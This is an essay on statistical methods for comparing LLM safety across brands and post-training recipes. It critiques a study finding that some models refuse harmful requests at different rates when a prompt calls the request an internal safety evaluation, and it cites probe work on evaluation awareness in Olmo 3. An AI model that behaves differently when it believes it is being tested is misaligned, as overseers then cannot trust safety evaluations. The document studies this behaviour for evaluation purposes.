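| Each brand has one base checkpoint of its own | 5.3 |
| One brand built all its models on another brand's base | 3.6 |
| Each brand has several bases, ten in all, with two models on each | 11.8 |

An evaluator who groups by brand would report 5.3 in all three cases. That is too high if a company has built on a competitor's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and too low if a brand covers several separately trained bases. The table uses a ρ of 0.7 throughout, but the evaluator should re-estimate it for each grouping.

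Among the three Qwen and three Gemma models, emergent-misalignment scores differed by an average of 0.13 between two models of the same brand and 0.10 between two of different brands. The four models released in March and April 2025 had similar scores regardless of brand. Six models are too few to estimate ρ reliably, but these scores don't support a high value for models of the same brand.

Grouping by base checkpoint can also mislead. DeepSeek's six distilled R1 models would count as six independent models if grouped by base checkpoint, but as only about 1.3 if grouped by brand with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.7. The right figure is probably in between, because the models have different base checkpoints but share their training examples.

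### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

Both formulas assume that models in different groups are unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, two models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

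On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Both effects are small compared with the roughly 40% agreement between models of average accuracy that shared neither. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so a sample of only the best models may be less varied than its list of developers suggests.

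Correlated errors matter most when an evaluator uses several models as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With all nine judges in one group, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. A second method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Difficult items explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

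Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models from five families. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim at the rate

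p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, so less correlated errors reduce only the second term. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but shared acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An accurate judge from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from another family.

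With the first pair of correlations, 20 judges in four families of five provide about 3.2 independent votes. Ignoring the correlation between families, which adds 15 × 0.26 to the denominator, would raise that to about 8.2. These correlations describe errors on individual questions, so an evaluator has to estimate the ρ for models' overall refusal rates separately.

### Four remedies and where they fail

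The simplest remedy is to keep one model per lineage. This works well if the evaluator knows the lineages and has a rule for choosing within them, but it discards most of the data. The results can also depend heavily on which model is kept, as the Qwen scores show. The chosen models may still share a teacher or much of their pretraining text.

Random effects let the evaluator keep all the models. The evaluator models each score as the sum of an overall average, a shift shared by the whole group, and a remainder specific to the model. The correlation ρ is the group shifts' share of the total variance. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual testing, gives each family its own baseline accuracy and lets the effect of size differ between families. It warns that without these terms, the confidence intervals would be too narrow. With only four families, though, the estimate of how much families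 vary is based on four values. If that estimate is near zero, the analysis will again treat all 20 models as independent.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares six models using random effects for test questions, and finds that they can change which ranking claims readers should believe. The paper's first attempt shows that this depends on specifying the random effects correctly.

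Crossed effects, which suit sets like DeepSeek's distilled models, give each score one shift for the base checkpoint and another for the recipe. To separate the two shifts, the sample needs bases that appear with several recipes and recipes that appear on several bases. If every developer uses its own recipe on its own base, no calculation can separate the shifts. A recipe may also work better on some bases than on others, but with only one score per combination, this difference can't be separated from noise. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across benchmarks and languages, leaves out its three-way interaction for the same reason.

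Leaving out one lineage at a time shows whether a result depends on a single group. In the emergent-misalignment benchmark, the average over all eight models is 0.23. It falls to 0.18 without Mistral's one model and rises to 0.28 without Qwen's three. This check is easy and worth reporting, but it doesn't correct a confidence interval that was too narrow. It can also miss a hidden link between lineages. If two lineages learned from the same undisclosed teacher model, removing one leaves the teacher's influence in the other.

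### Family trees in biology and linguistics

Biologists and linguists have dealt with the same problem for much longer. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) traces it to 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies may share customs because of common history. Both fields first tried to choose independent samples, but that meant discarding most of the data, and the remaining cases still weren't fully independent. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that treating related species as independent exaggerates statistical significance. Biologists then developed phylogenetic comparative methods, which keep all the species and include their family tree in the calculation.

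In the simplest version, a trait changes at random along the branches of the tree. Two species share every change from before their lines split, so their covariance is proportional to the length of the path they share. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, calculated effective sample sizes for estimating the ancestral value of a trait. The effective sample size was 5.54 for a tree of 25 plant species and 6.11 for a tree of 49 mammal species. In each case, about 15 well-chosen species gave nearly as much information as the full set. Ané also proved a general upper limit on the effective sample size, kT/t, where k is the number of branches leaving the root, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the distance from root to tip. For four lineages whose members share 70% of their history, the limit is 4/0.7, or about 5.7, the same as before.

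Random effects for families capture only part of this structure. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) explains why, using languages as the example. These random effects treat Spanish and Portuguese as no more closely related than Spanish and Greek, because all three belong to one family. They also assume that languages are equally closely related within every family, although the Mongolic languages separated 700 to 800 years ago and the Afro-Asiatic languages more than 10,000 years ago.

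Jäger tested how accounting for relatedness between languages changes correlations. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 if the languages are treated as independent. Within families, the correlation was about −0.07, and in an analysis that also used a tree it was −0.04, with an interval that included zero. The apparent relationship came from differences between families. Jäger also tested whether languages that use prefixes tend to use prepositions. The family analysis was inconclusive about whether this link held within families, but the tree analysis found that it did, with a correlation of 0.35. In both cases, adding families greatly improved the fit, and adding the tree improved it further.

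Language models have a similar structure. A random effect for "Qwen" treats two fine-tunes of one checkpoint as no more closely related than two Qwen generations. A tree can represent the difference, but the analyst has to choose the branch lengths. If branch length measures training compute, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 share only the compute that went into Kimi K2.5, so their expected correlation is about 0.2. But if Cursor's coding training barely affected how they refuse requests, their refusals could be almost identical. A sensible analysis would try several definitions of branch length.

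### Merged and distilled models

A model made by averaging the weights of two others has two parents, but a tree allows each model only one, so one parent has to be left out. Biologists face the same problem with hybrid species. *Stochastic models in phylogenetic comparative methods* (Bartoszek, 2013) uses networks for these species, because a network's branches can rejoin.

Distillation is more like one language borrowing words from another. Olmo 3 and its teacher DeepSeek R1, for example, would be on separate trees. Jäger notes that a family tree doesn't account for contact between languages, and Macklin-Cordes and Round distinguish this transfer from similarity caused by a shared environment. For language models, a shared environment could mean the same web text or popular benchmarks. If the teacher is known, the evaluator can add a random effect for it alongside the tree.

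An evaluator can measure how similar models are from their answers. *PhyloLM* (2024) builds a tree by comparing how models continue a set of prompts. It correctly reconstructed the relationships among five Mistral models, but its trees place every model at the tip of a branch, even one that is the ancestor of others. Because the method compares behaviour, it can pick up a shared teacher as well as shared weights. This makes it less reliable for tracing ancestry, but possibly more useful for estimating how similarly models will behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also works from ordinary chat answers but ranks pairs of models differently from PhyloLM, so the choice of measure affects which models appear most similar. The evaluator should use different prompts for grouping the models and for comparing them, because otherwise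 the groups will depend on the results of the comparison.

### When the recipe is missing

All these methods need information that developers often withhold. Developers have more reason to describe a careful refusal stage than to disclose that they skipped it. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

Suppose the developers of eight out of 20 models describe refusal training and the other 12 don't mention it. All eight documented models had the training, but the true share among all 20 could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Filling in the gaps from similar documented models wouldn't help, because it would count all 12 undocumented models as having had the training. Adjusting for size or country would help only if, among models of the same size and country, disclosure was unrelated to whether the training took place.

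Missing documentation can also distort comparisons of behaviour. Suppose the eight models with documented refusal training comply with 10% of harmful requests on average, and the other 12 comply with 25%. If none of the 12 had refusal training, the gap between trained and untrained models is 15 percentage points. If six of the 12 had it and comply with 10%, the other six must average 40%, and the gap is 30 points. If all 12 had it, the sample contains no untrained models to compare. An evaluator can calculate the result under each assumption and report the range.

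Missing documentation can also make a sample look more independent than it is. Macklin-Cordes and Round point out that two languages may count as unrelated only because nobody has documented them well enough to find the connection. Kim and colleagues found a possible case among language models, two with no publicly stated link that they knew of. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Since lineage tests can miss a shared teacher, the evaluator can calculate the effective sample size twice, first treating all unknown teachers as different, then treating those most likely to be the same as one teacher.

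## Deciding what caused a difference between two models

An assistant's score on a safety test depends on at least four things:

Y = f(M, R, C, S)

M is the base model, R is the post-training recipe, C is the running conditions, and S is the scoring method, including any model that acts as a judge. The evaluator chooses C and S and can keep them the same for every model. This matters because changing C alone can change the results. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching on Qwen3 1.7B's thinking mode raised its rate of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. Developers choose M and R, and both usually differ between brands, so their effects are much harder to separate.

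### Why two finished assistants are not enough

Suppose assistant A refuses 60% of a set of harmful requests and assistant B refuses 45%, under the same conditions and with the same judge. In the simplest case, the base model contributes an amount m, the recipe contributes an amount r, and the two add up. Then

Y_A − Y_B = (m_A − m_B) + (r_A − r_B) = 15 points

The 15-point difference between A and B could come entirely from their recipes or entirely from their base models. A's recipe could also have added 25 points more than B's, while A's base model started 10 points lower. The test measures only the total difference, and using more prompts would make that measurement more precise without showing how much each cause contributed. Testing more brands wouldn't show this either, because each brand adds one score but two unknowns, its base model's starting score and its recipe's effect.

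Much of the difference between two models can come from their base models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, made from 25 mixes of pretraining data with three pretraining runs per mix. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The finished models still differed in how often they failed to refuse jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around safeguards). The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training examples for 19%.

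About four-fifths of the variation therefore came from the base models, although the recipe never changed. These shares are rough (the interval for the pretraining data is 12% to 70%) and may differ in larger models. The experiment also shows the risk of relying on one model per group. When Chang and colleagues compared two data mixes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons put the mixes in the opposite order from the averages of all six models per mix.

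### Four comparisons, from strongest to weakest

The strongest comparison applies two known recipes to one base model. Because the base is the same, any difference beyond the noise between training runs comes from the recipes. Olmo 3 7B allows this comparison because the Allen Institute published the recipes for both its Think and Instruct versions. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, Latif and colleagues found that Think gave unsafe final answers 7.6% of the time and Instruct 3.9%. They don't attribute the gap to reasoning, because the two recipes also differ in data and objectives. Separating these factors would take an experiment that changes only one of them.

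Llama 3.1 8B allows a similar comparison. The Allen Institute's model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT*, lists Meta's base model as the starting point for Tülu 3. Meta made its own assistant from the same base, so any systematic difference between the two assistants must come from post-training. But only the Tülu recipe is fully public, so an outsider couldn't describe Meta's post-training in the same detail.

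A matched pair provides the next strongest evidence. Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it shows what post-training as a whole changed, but not which part of post-training caused the change. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares ten public pairs and states this limit. The models' internal structure also changed in different directions from pair to pair, so a finding about one brand's post-training may not hold for another's.

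An evaluator who has a matched pair from each of two brands can subtract one pair's change from the other's. This removes the difference between the base models' starting levels, but it needs more assumptions than using a single pair does.

Directly comparing two brands' assistants gives the weakest evidence about what caused a difference between them. The comparison can still be enough for choosing a model, because users experience the combined effect of the base model and its post-training.

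### Subtracting one matched pair from another

Suppose A's base model refuses 25% of the requests and B's refuses 35%. Post-training then added 35 points in A and 10 in B:

(60 − 25) − (45 − 35) = 35 − 10 = 25 points

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. The raw gap of 15 points understates the difference between the two post-trainings because A started 10 points lower. A could also refuse more often even if B's post-training had increased refusals more. If A's base had refused 50% and B's 20%, post-training would have added 10 points in A and 25 in B.

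The most important assumption is that refusal means the same thing in a base model as in an assistant. A base model continues text, so how often it "refuses" depends heavily on the preceding text. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the Olmo 3 7B base model 200 unsafe prompts in a simple user-and-assistant format, and it refused 56.3% of the time. When they supplied the first words of the answer, the rate ranged from 17.7% after "Sure," to 99.4% after "I'm sorry". With "Okay,", the model refused 38.3% of the time when the word followed a space and 81.9% when it followed a full stop and two line breaks.

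A base model therefore has a different refusal rate for each prompt format. If another reasonable format raised the refusal rate of A's base model from 25% to 45% and left B's unchanged, the difference-in-differences would shrink from 25 points to 5. The evaluator should try several formats and report the range.

A base model that doesn't refuse a request may still not help with it, since it can repeat the question or drift to another subject. When the Olmo base model didn't refuse an unsafe prompt, a judge model labelled its response harmful only 62% of the time, so harmful help is worth scoring separately from refusal. The evaluator can also test the assistant on the wording used for the base model, so that a change in phrasing can't explain the difference between them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this in a study of why models agree with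 users.

A difference-in-differences usually assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the treatment, which is easy to accept here because a model's weights don't change unless someone trains them. But the 25-point difference compares A's recipe on A's base with B's recipe on B's base. To conclude that A's recipe would also have added more refusals to B's base than B's recipe did, the evaluator has to assume that both bases respond to training in much the same way. If A's base learns more readily from examples of refusal, identical recipes could have produced gains of 35 and 10 points.

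Which model changed more can also depend on the scale. In this example, post-training multiplied the odds of refusal by 4.5 in A and by about 1.5 in B, so A's gain is larger on either scale. But a model that rises from 40% to 60% gains more percentage points than one that rises from 85% to 97% (20 against 12), even though its odds increase less (2.25 times against 5.7). When base rates are far apart or close to 0% or 100%, it is best to report both measures.

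The subtraction also treats the base model as the state before alignment, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found paragraphs in Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". If a developer puts more such text into mid-training, its base model will refuse more, and post-training will appear to have less effect on refusals.

The result is also noisier than the raw gap because it combines four measurements. With 200 independent prompts per model, the standard error is about 4.9 points for the 15-point gap and about 6.7 points for the 25-point difference. Using the same prompts for all four models usually reduces both standard errors. Neither includes the variation between training runs that Chang and colleagues measured.

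### A study of evaluation framing

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) asked whether models respond differently to the same request when the prompt describes it as a test. If they do, safety benchmarks may be a poor guide to how models treat ordinary users. The study is a good example because it draws causal conclusions from both a matched pair of models and a comparison between brands.

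Burnat and Davidson wrote 20 items, ranging from requests for malware to a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, and worded each in two ways. Before each request, they added a context that described it as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. Each checkpoint answered every version seven times, once with no randomness and three times at each of two higher temperatures, for a total of 20 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 840 responses per checkpoint.

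The study covered five assistants (Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B) and one base model, Olmo 3 7B. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labelled each response as a refusal, harmful compliance, a continuation of the prompt as if it were a template, or off topic. It saw the request and the response but not the context, so the word "evaluation" couldn't directly influence its labels.

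The Olmo assistant refused 59.3% of the time in the evaluation context, 55.0% in the live context and 47.5% in the neutral one. The 11.8-point rise from neutral to evaluation was statistically significant (p = 0.007). This table compares the evaluation and live contexts. Positive numbers mean a higher rate in the evaluation context, and p-values are in brackets.

| Model | Refusal, in points | Harmful compliance, in points |
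|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B base | −10.7 (0.011) | +5.7 (0.055) |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | +4.3 (0.141) | −3.6 (0.024) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | −15.0 (0.003) | +12.1 (0.003) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −8.9 (0.054) | +9.3 (0.005) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −19.6 (0.001) | +17.5 (0.005) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −7.1 (0.093) | 0.0 (0.844) |

The Olmo assistant was the only model that refused more in the evaluation context than in the live one, while its base model refused more in the live one. Burnat and Davidson conclude that alignment reversed the effect in Olmo, and that the pattern is specific to Olmo's alignment pipeline.

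### How strong the reversal is

The matched pair is the best part of the study. Comparing contexts within each model also makes it somewhat easier to compare a base model with an assistant, because if the judge overcounts the base model's refusals by the same amount in every context, the error cancels out.

The statistical evidence is still weak. The Olmo assistant's 4.3-point rise in refusals could easily be due to chance. Its harmful compliance fell by 3.6 points, but only six of the 20 items showed any difference, and one item produced 29 of the model's 48 harmful responses. The p-value for this fall rises from 0.024 to 0.175 in a regression that accounts for repeated answers to the same item.

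Burnat and Davidson's main test of whether post-training changed the effect compares the evaluation context with the neutral one. It gives p = 0.050 for refusal and 0.025 for harmful compliance. When they repeatedly resampled the items, the p-values rose to 0.062 and 0.18, although the direction for harmful compliance stayed the same in 99.5% of the samples. They attribute the higher p-value for harmful compliance to the small number of harmful responses. The results make a change in Olmo plausible, but 20 items are too few to establish it firmly.

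Some of the refusals the judge counted may also not have been refusals. The Olmo base wrote 433 tokens on average and the assistant wrote 31. On the items that leaned towards harm, about 51% of the assistant's outputs were empty, and the judge's instructions classed an empty answer as a refusal. An empty output could be a learned way of declining or a problem with the template or software. If the context changed how often the model returned nothing, the study would count that as a change in caution.

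The judge also had no category for an ordinary helpful answer, so it had to give a good summary of *Pride and Prejudice* a label that didn't fit. In the neutral context, it put 45.0% of the Olmo assistant's responses in the template category. Someone would have to read them to find out how many were simply correct answers.

The base model's higher refusal rate in the live context may not indicate caution either. Mentioning a live user could make the prompt look more like a chatbot transcript, and such transcripts contain refusals the base model could imitate. Burnat and Davidson also acknowledge that the phrase "internal safety evaluation" mentions both safety and testing, so a model could be reacting to either. They left testing whether the context matters more than an ordinary change of wording to later work.

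### Which part of post-training was responsible

Even a firmly established reversal wouldn't show which training stage caused it. Burnat and Davidson list supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three stages between the base and the assistant. But Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct version from the fine-tuned Think model, which adds another round of fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the same sequence. The matched pair therefore also differs by training on long reasoning, even though the finished Instruct model doesn't display such reasoning.

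The Allen Institute has released the checkpoints between the two models, so each checkpoint can be compared with the next. Latif and colleagues did this for unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After Think fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After Instruct fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
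| Finished Instruct model | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Most of the fall in the rate of unsafe answers came from the first round of fine-tuning. DPO then raised the rate on both benchmarks. An evaluator who saw only the first and last rows would know that post-training made the model safer overall, but not that DPO had reversed part of the earlier improvement.

The effect of the evaluation context could have developed differently during training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked in Olmo 3's internal activity for a signal that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. They found it in the base model, and it became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed about the same through DPO and the final Think model. This makes supervised fine-tuning a sensible stage to check first. But artificially strengthening the signal had a larger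 effect on the model's output after each later stage, and Heidari and colleagues didn't measure refusals. Running Burnat and Davidson's 20 items on the intermediate checkpoints would show more directly when the effect arose.

Burnat and Davidson suggest that Olmo's preference data may consist mostly of refusals written for evaluation-style prompts, but they say they didn't examine the data. The data is public, and its overall mix makes this explanation unlikely. Ettinger and colleagues count about 110,000 prompts from three safety collections among the 2.15 million used for Instruct fine-tuning (5%), and about 27,000 among the 260,000 used for DPO (10%). Many of the DPO pairs contrast a large model's answer with a small model's, rather than a refusal with a harmful answer. A small number of examples could still have taught the model to react to the word "evaluation", and searching the data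 for such phrases would be an easy way to test this.

The same documentation contains a possible reason for the assistant's short answers. In the chat portion of the DPO data, Ettinger and colleagues removed pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens, because they wanted the model to be concise. Post-training therefore changed answer length for reasons unrelated to safety, and length may affect how a judge labels a response.

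### The claims about other brands

Burnat and Davidson tested no base models for Mistral, Phi or Llama, so their comparison between brands doesn't adjust for differences between the base models. The models also differ in training recipe and size, and any of these differences could explain why Olmo stands out.

Without a result for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, we can't tell how much Meta's post-training changed the effect on refusals. In Olmo, post-training moved the effect by 15.0 points, from −10.7 to +4.3. The Llama assistant's effect was −19.6. If its base had an effect of −34.6, Meta's post-training would have moved it by the same 15.0 points, and the gap between the two assistants would come entirely from their bases. If the Llama base had no effect, Meta's post-training would have produced the whole −19.6.

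Burnat and Davidson say they limited the base comparison to Olmo because no other family in the study offers a matched pair at the same scale under comparable licensing. But Meta has published base models for both Llama sizes they tested. Ai2's Tülu card names both, and Microsoft's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B* offers the smaller one as a separate download. Meta's licence is more restrictive than Olmo's, but Burnat and Davidson still tested the Llama assistants.

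Mistral also has a base model of the right size, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503, which NVIDIA (2024) lists as the base of another Mistral model. The Mistral assistant in the study is an update of the Small 3.1 assistant, so it very probably has the same base. Comparisons between base models and their assistants are common. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes them in several families and reports that only Phi-4 had no released base. Later studies could therefore add the pairs missing from this one, at least for Llama and Mistral.

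The study's descriptions of the brands' alignment aren't reliable enough to explain the differences either. It calls Mistral's alignment "safety-focused", but the release notes for Small 3.2, as reproduced by Ollama, a service for running models locally, don't mention safety. They list better instruction following, fewer repetitive answers and more reliable function calling. Mistral may still have done safety training, but the notes don't support the label.

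The label for Llama, "Meta RLHF", fits Meta's wording better. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* includes Meta's statement that the tuned versions use supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. But Meta used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for Llama 2 and switched to DPO for Llama 3, so the label gives little information about the actual method. For Phi, the study refers to alignment that relies heavily on synthetic data. Microsoft's Phi models are best known for using synthetic data in pretraining, which would be a property of the base model, not the alignment.

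The comparison between the two Llama sizes has a similar problem. Burnat and Davidson say that the version of the alignment data is the same for both models, but later say that it varies with model size. The effect had the same direction at 8B and 70B and was smaller at 70B, but the results don't show that model size caused the difference.

### What happened under a second judge

Burnat and Davidson also had Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's safety classifier, label all 5,040 responses as safe or unsafe. They then repeated the test of whether the evaluation context changed the odds of a harmful response differently in each of the other assistants than in Olmo. The figures are differences in log-odds, and 0 would mean the same effect as in Olmo.

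| Assistant compared with Olmo 3 Instruct | Qwen judge | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 1.25 (p = 0.012) | 0.43 (p = 0.127) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.25 (p = 0.006) | 0.40 (p = 0.122) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 (p = 0.013) | 0.49 (p = 0.036) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 (p = 0.174) | 0.10 (p = 0.634) |

Three of the four differences were significant with the Qwen judge, but only one was with Llama Guard. All four kept the same sign with Llama Guard but shrank by about two-thirds or more, so most of the evidence that the brands differ disappeared.

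Qwen's label depended on whether the model had helped with the harmful task, while Llama Guard's depended on whether the text contained unsafe material. Llama Guard sometimes marked a refusal as unsafe for naming the dangerous subject, and passed general explanations that Qwen counted as harmful help. For Llama 3.1 70B, the two judges agreed less often than expected by chance (a kappa of −0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

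Agreement between the two judges was highest for the Olmo assistant, at 0.42, partly because of how empty responses were labeled. Llama Guard had marked 45% of empty responses as unsafe, so Burnat and Davidson relabeled all empty responses as safe. Qwen's instructions had already classified them as refusals. The Olmo assistant often returned empty responses, which guaranteed that both judges' labels would count many of the same responses as harmless.

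Burnat and Davidson note that the Olmo assistant still had a lower rate of harmful responses in the evaluation context when Llama Guard replaced Qwen as the judge. But Llama Guard marked 38 of 280 responses unsafe in that context and 45 of 280 in the live one, a gap that could easily be chance. Llama Guard also doesn't label refusals, so the differences in refusal still depend on the Qwen judge.

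Other studies suggest that the direction of an effect is often more reliable than its level. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measures how far a question's political wording shifts models' answers. The average effects were similar with each of three judges, but the share of question pairs in which seven open-weight models switched sides with the wording ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. A reader who compared figures from different judges could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference between models.

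A judge that treats one brand's style differently from another's can seriously distort a comparison, while one that is stricter with every model has little effect. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how models slant factual material when given a goal, tests for this by rescoring the same texts with a second judge. Replacing a Qwen judge with a Llama judge raised the measured slant from 0.185 to 0.294 for Qwen's texts and from 0.234 to 0.315 for Llama's. The two increases differed by only 0.029, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.096, so there was no clear sign of favouritism. Anyone comparing brands can run this check without generating new answers. If the judges disagree about the brands, people should read a sample of the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

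### Wording that fits the evidence

A causal verb such as "raised" or "reduced" needs a comparison that holds the other likely causes fixed. These wordings use the Olmo results and the invented assistants A and B.

| Evidence | Wording it can support |
|---|---|
| One base, two recipes that differ in one ingredient, several training runs | "On this base model, replacing the safety data reduced unsafe answers." |
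| One base, two known recipes | "Olmo 3's Instruct recipe led to fewer unsafe answers than its Think recipe. The comparison doesn't show which part of the recipe was responsible." |
| One matched pair | "Post-training as a whole reduced Olmo 3's unsafe answers on this test." |
| Two matched pairs | "Post-training added 35 points of refusal in A and 10 in B, with the base models tested in this format." |
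| Two brands' assistants | "A refused 15 points more often than B. The cause is unknown." |
| Two brands' assistants and two judges that disagree | "The brands differed when the judge looked for harmful help, but not clearly when it looked for unsafe content." |

By this standard, Burnat and Davidson's main finding would read: "In a 20-item pilot, the Olmo 3 base model refused less often in an evaluation context than in a live one, while its assistant refused slightly more often. Some part of post-training may have caused this difference, although empty answers and differences in format could also have contributed. Assistants from three other brands refused less often in the evaluation context, according to one judge, but the study can't show why."

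## Inferring how a model was post-trained

Evaluators can learn something about an undocumented post-training recipe from two sources. The first is experiments on models with public recipes, which show what a method or dataset does when little else changes. The second is the undocumented model itself, because its activations and the text it writes carry traces of its training. Both sources can make some explanations more likely than others, but neither is enough to reconstruct the recipe.

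### Public recipes as controls

The Allen Institute names each checkpoint it releases after the stage of post-training that produced it. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists the sequence for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3, which starts with the base model, Olmo-3-1025-7B, and continues with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO and, after reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Tülu 3 8B follows the same pattern, and *Tulu 3* (2024) makes its data and recipe public. Ettinger and colleagues released a separate dataset for each stage of Olmo 3, under the name Dolci, along with the training logs.

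Besides comparing these checkpoints, outsiders can rerun a stage with something changed. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) did this with OLMo 2 1B. The experiment started from the last checkpoint before mid-training, restored both the weights and the optimizer state, and followed the Allen Institute's published settings. A treated model and a control then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with identical settings. Such experiments are affordable mainly for small models. Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training Olmo 3 32B took about 9 of the 56 days spent training it and cost roughly $440,000 of the $2.75 million total.

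Even with every checkpoint and all the data, the cause of a change can be hard to find. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints to choose a sauce. The base model picked pesto 5% of the time, the SFT checkpoint 27% and the DPO checkpoint 67%, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Preference training also changed which brands the model picked. A search of the 260,000 DPO pairs for advice on 26 product categories found the brand in question in only three preferred answers and one rejected answer. The data may contain indirect associations that the search missed. Other models judged half of the pairs, so their general taste may also have carried over to subjects the pairs never mention. Someone with only the finished model would probably guess that the developer had trained it on recommendations for those brands, though the search found almost none.

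### Changing only the method

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six preference-training methods, DPO, PPO, GRPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO is the conventional algorithm for RLHF. GRPO replaces part of PPO with a comparison between each answer and the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. SimPO is a version of DPO that doesn't use the reference checkpoint, KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, and ORPO combines preference training with SFT. An automated judge then scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

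| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |

Two models collapsed under ORPO, but otherwise no method changed a score by more than 0.3 points. SimPO gave Llama its largest gain and SmolLM its largest loss. Nobody could identify the method from scores like these, because each score is based on 80 turns of conversation and the differences may be no larger than the variation between training runs.

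The models' internals differed more. Sinha and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the model's activations. KTO and GRPO made the two easier to separate, PPO and SimPO had little effect, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen. But the pattern depended on the model, so it can't be used to identify the method.

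The comparison is also narrower than its description suggests. The "base" model for each family is the public assistant, which its developer had already post-trained, so the experiment measures the effect of a second round of preference training. The training changed only small add-on matrices, and PPO and GRPO used a different version of the preference data from DPO and SimPO.

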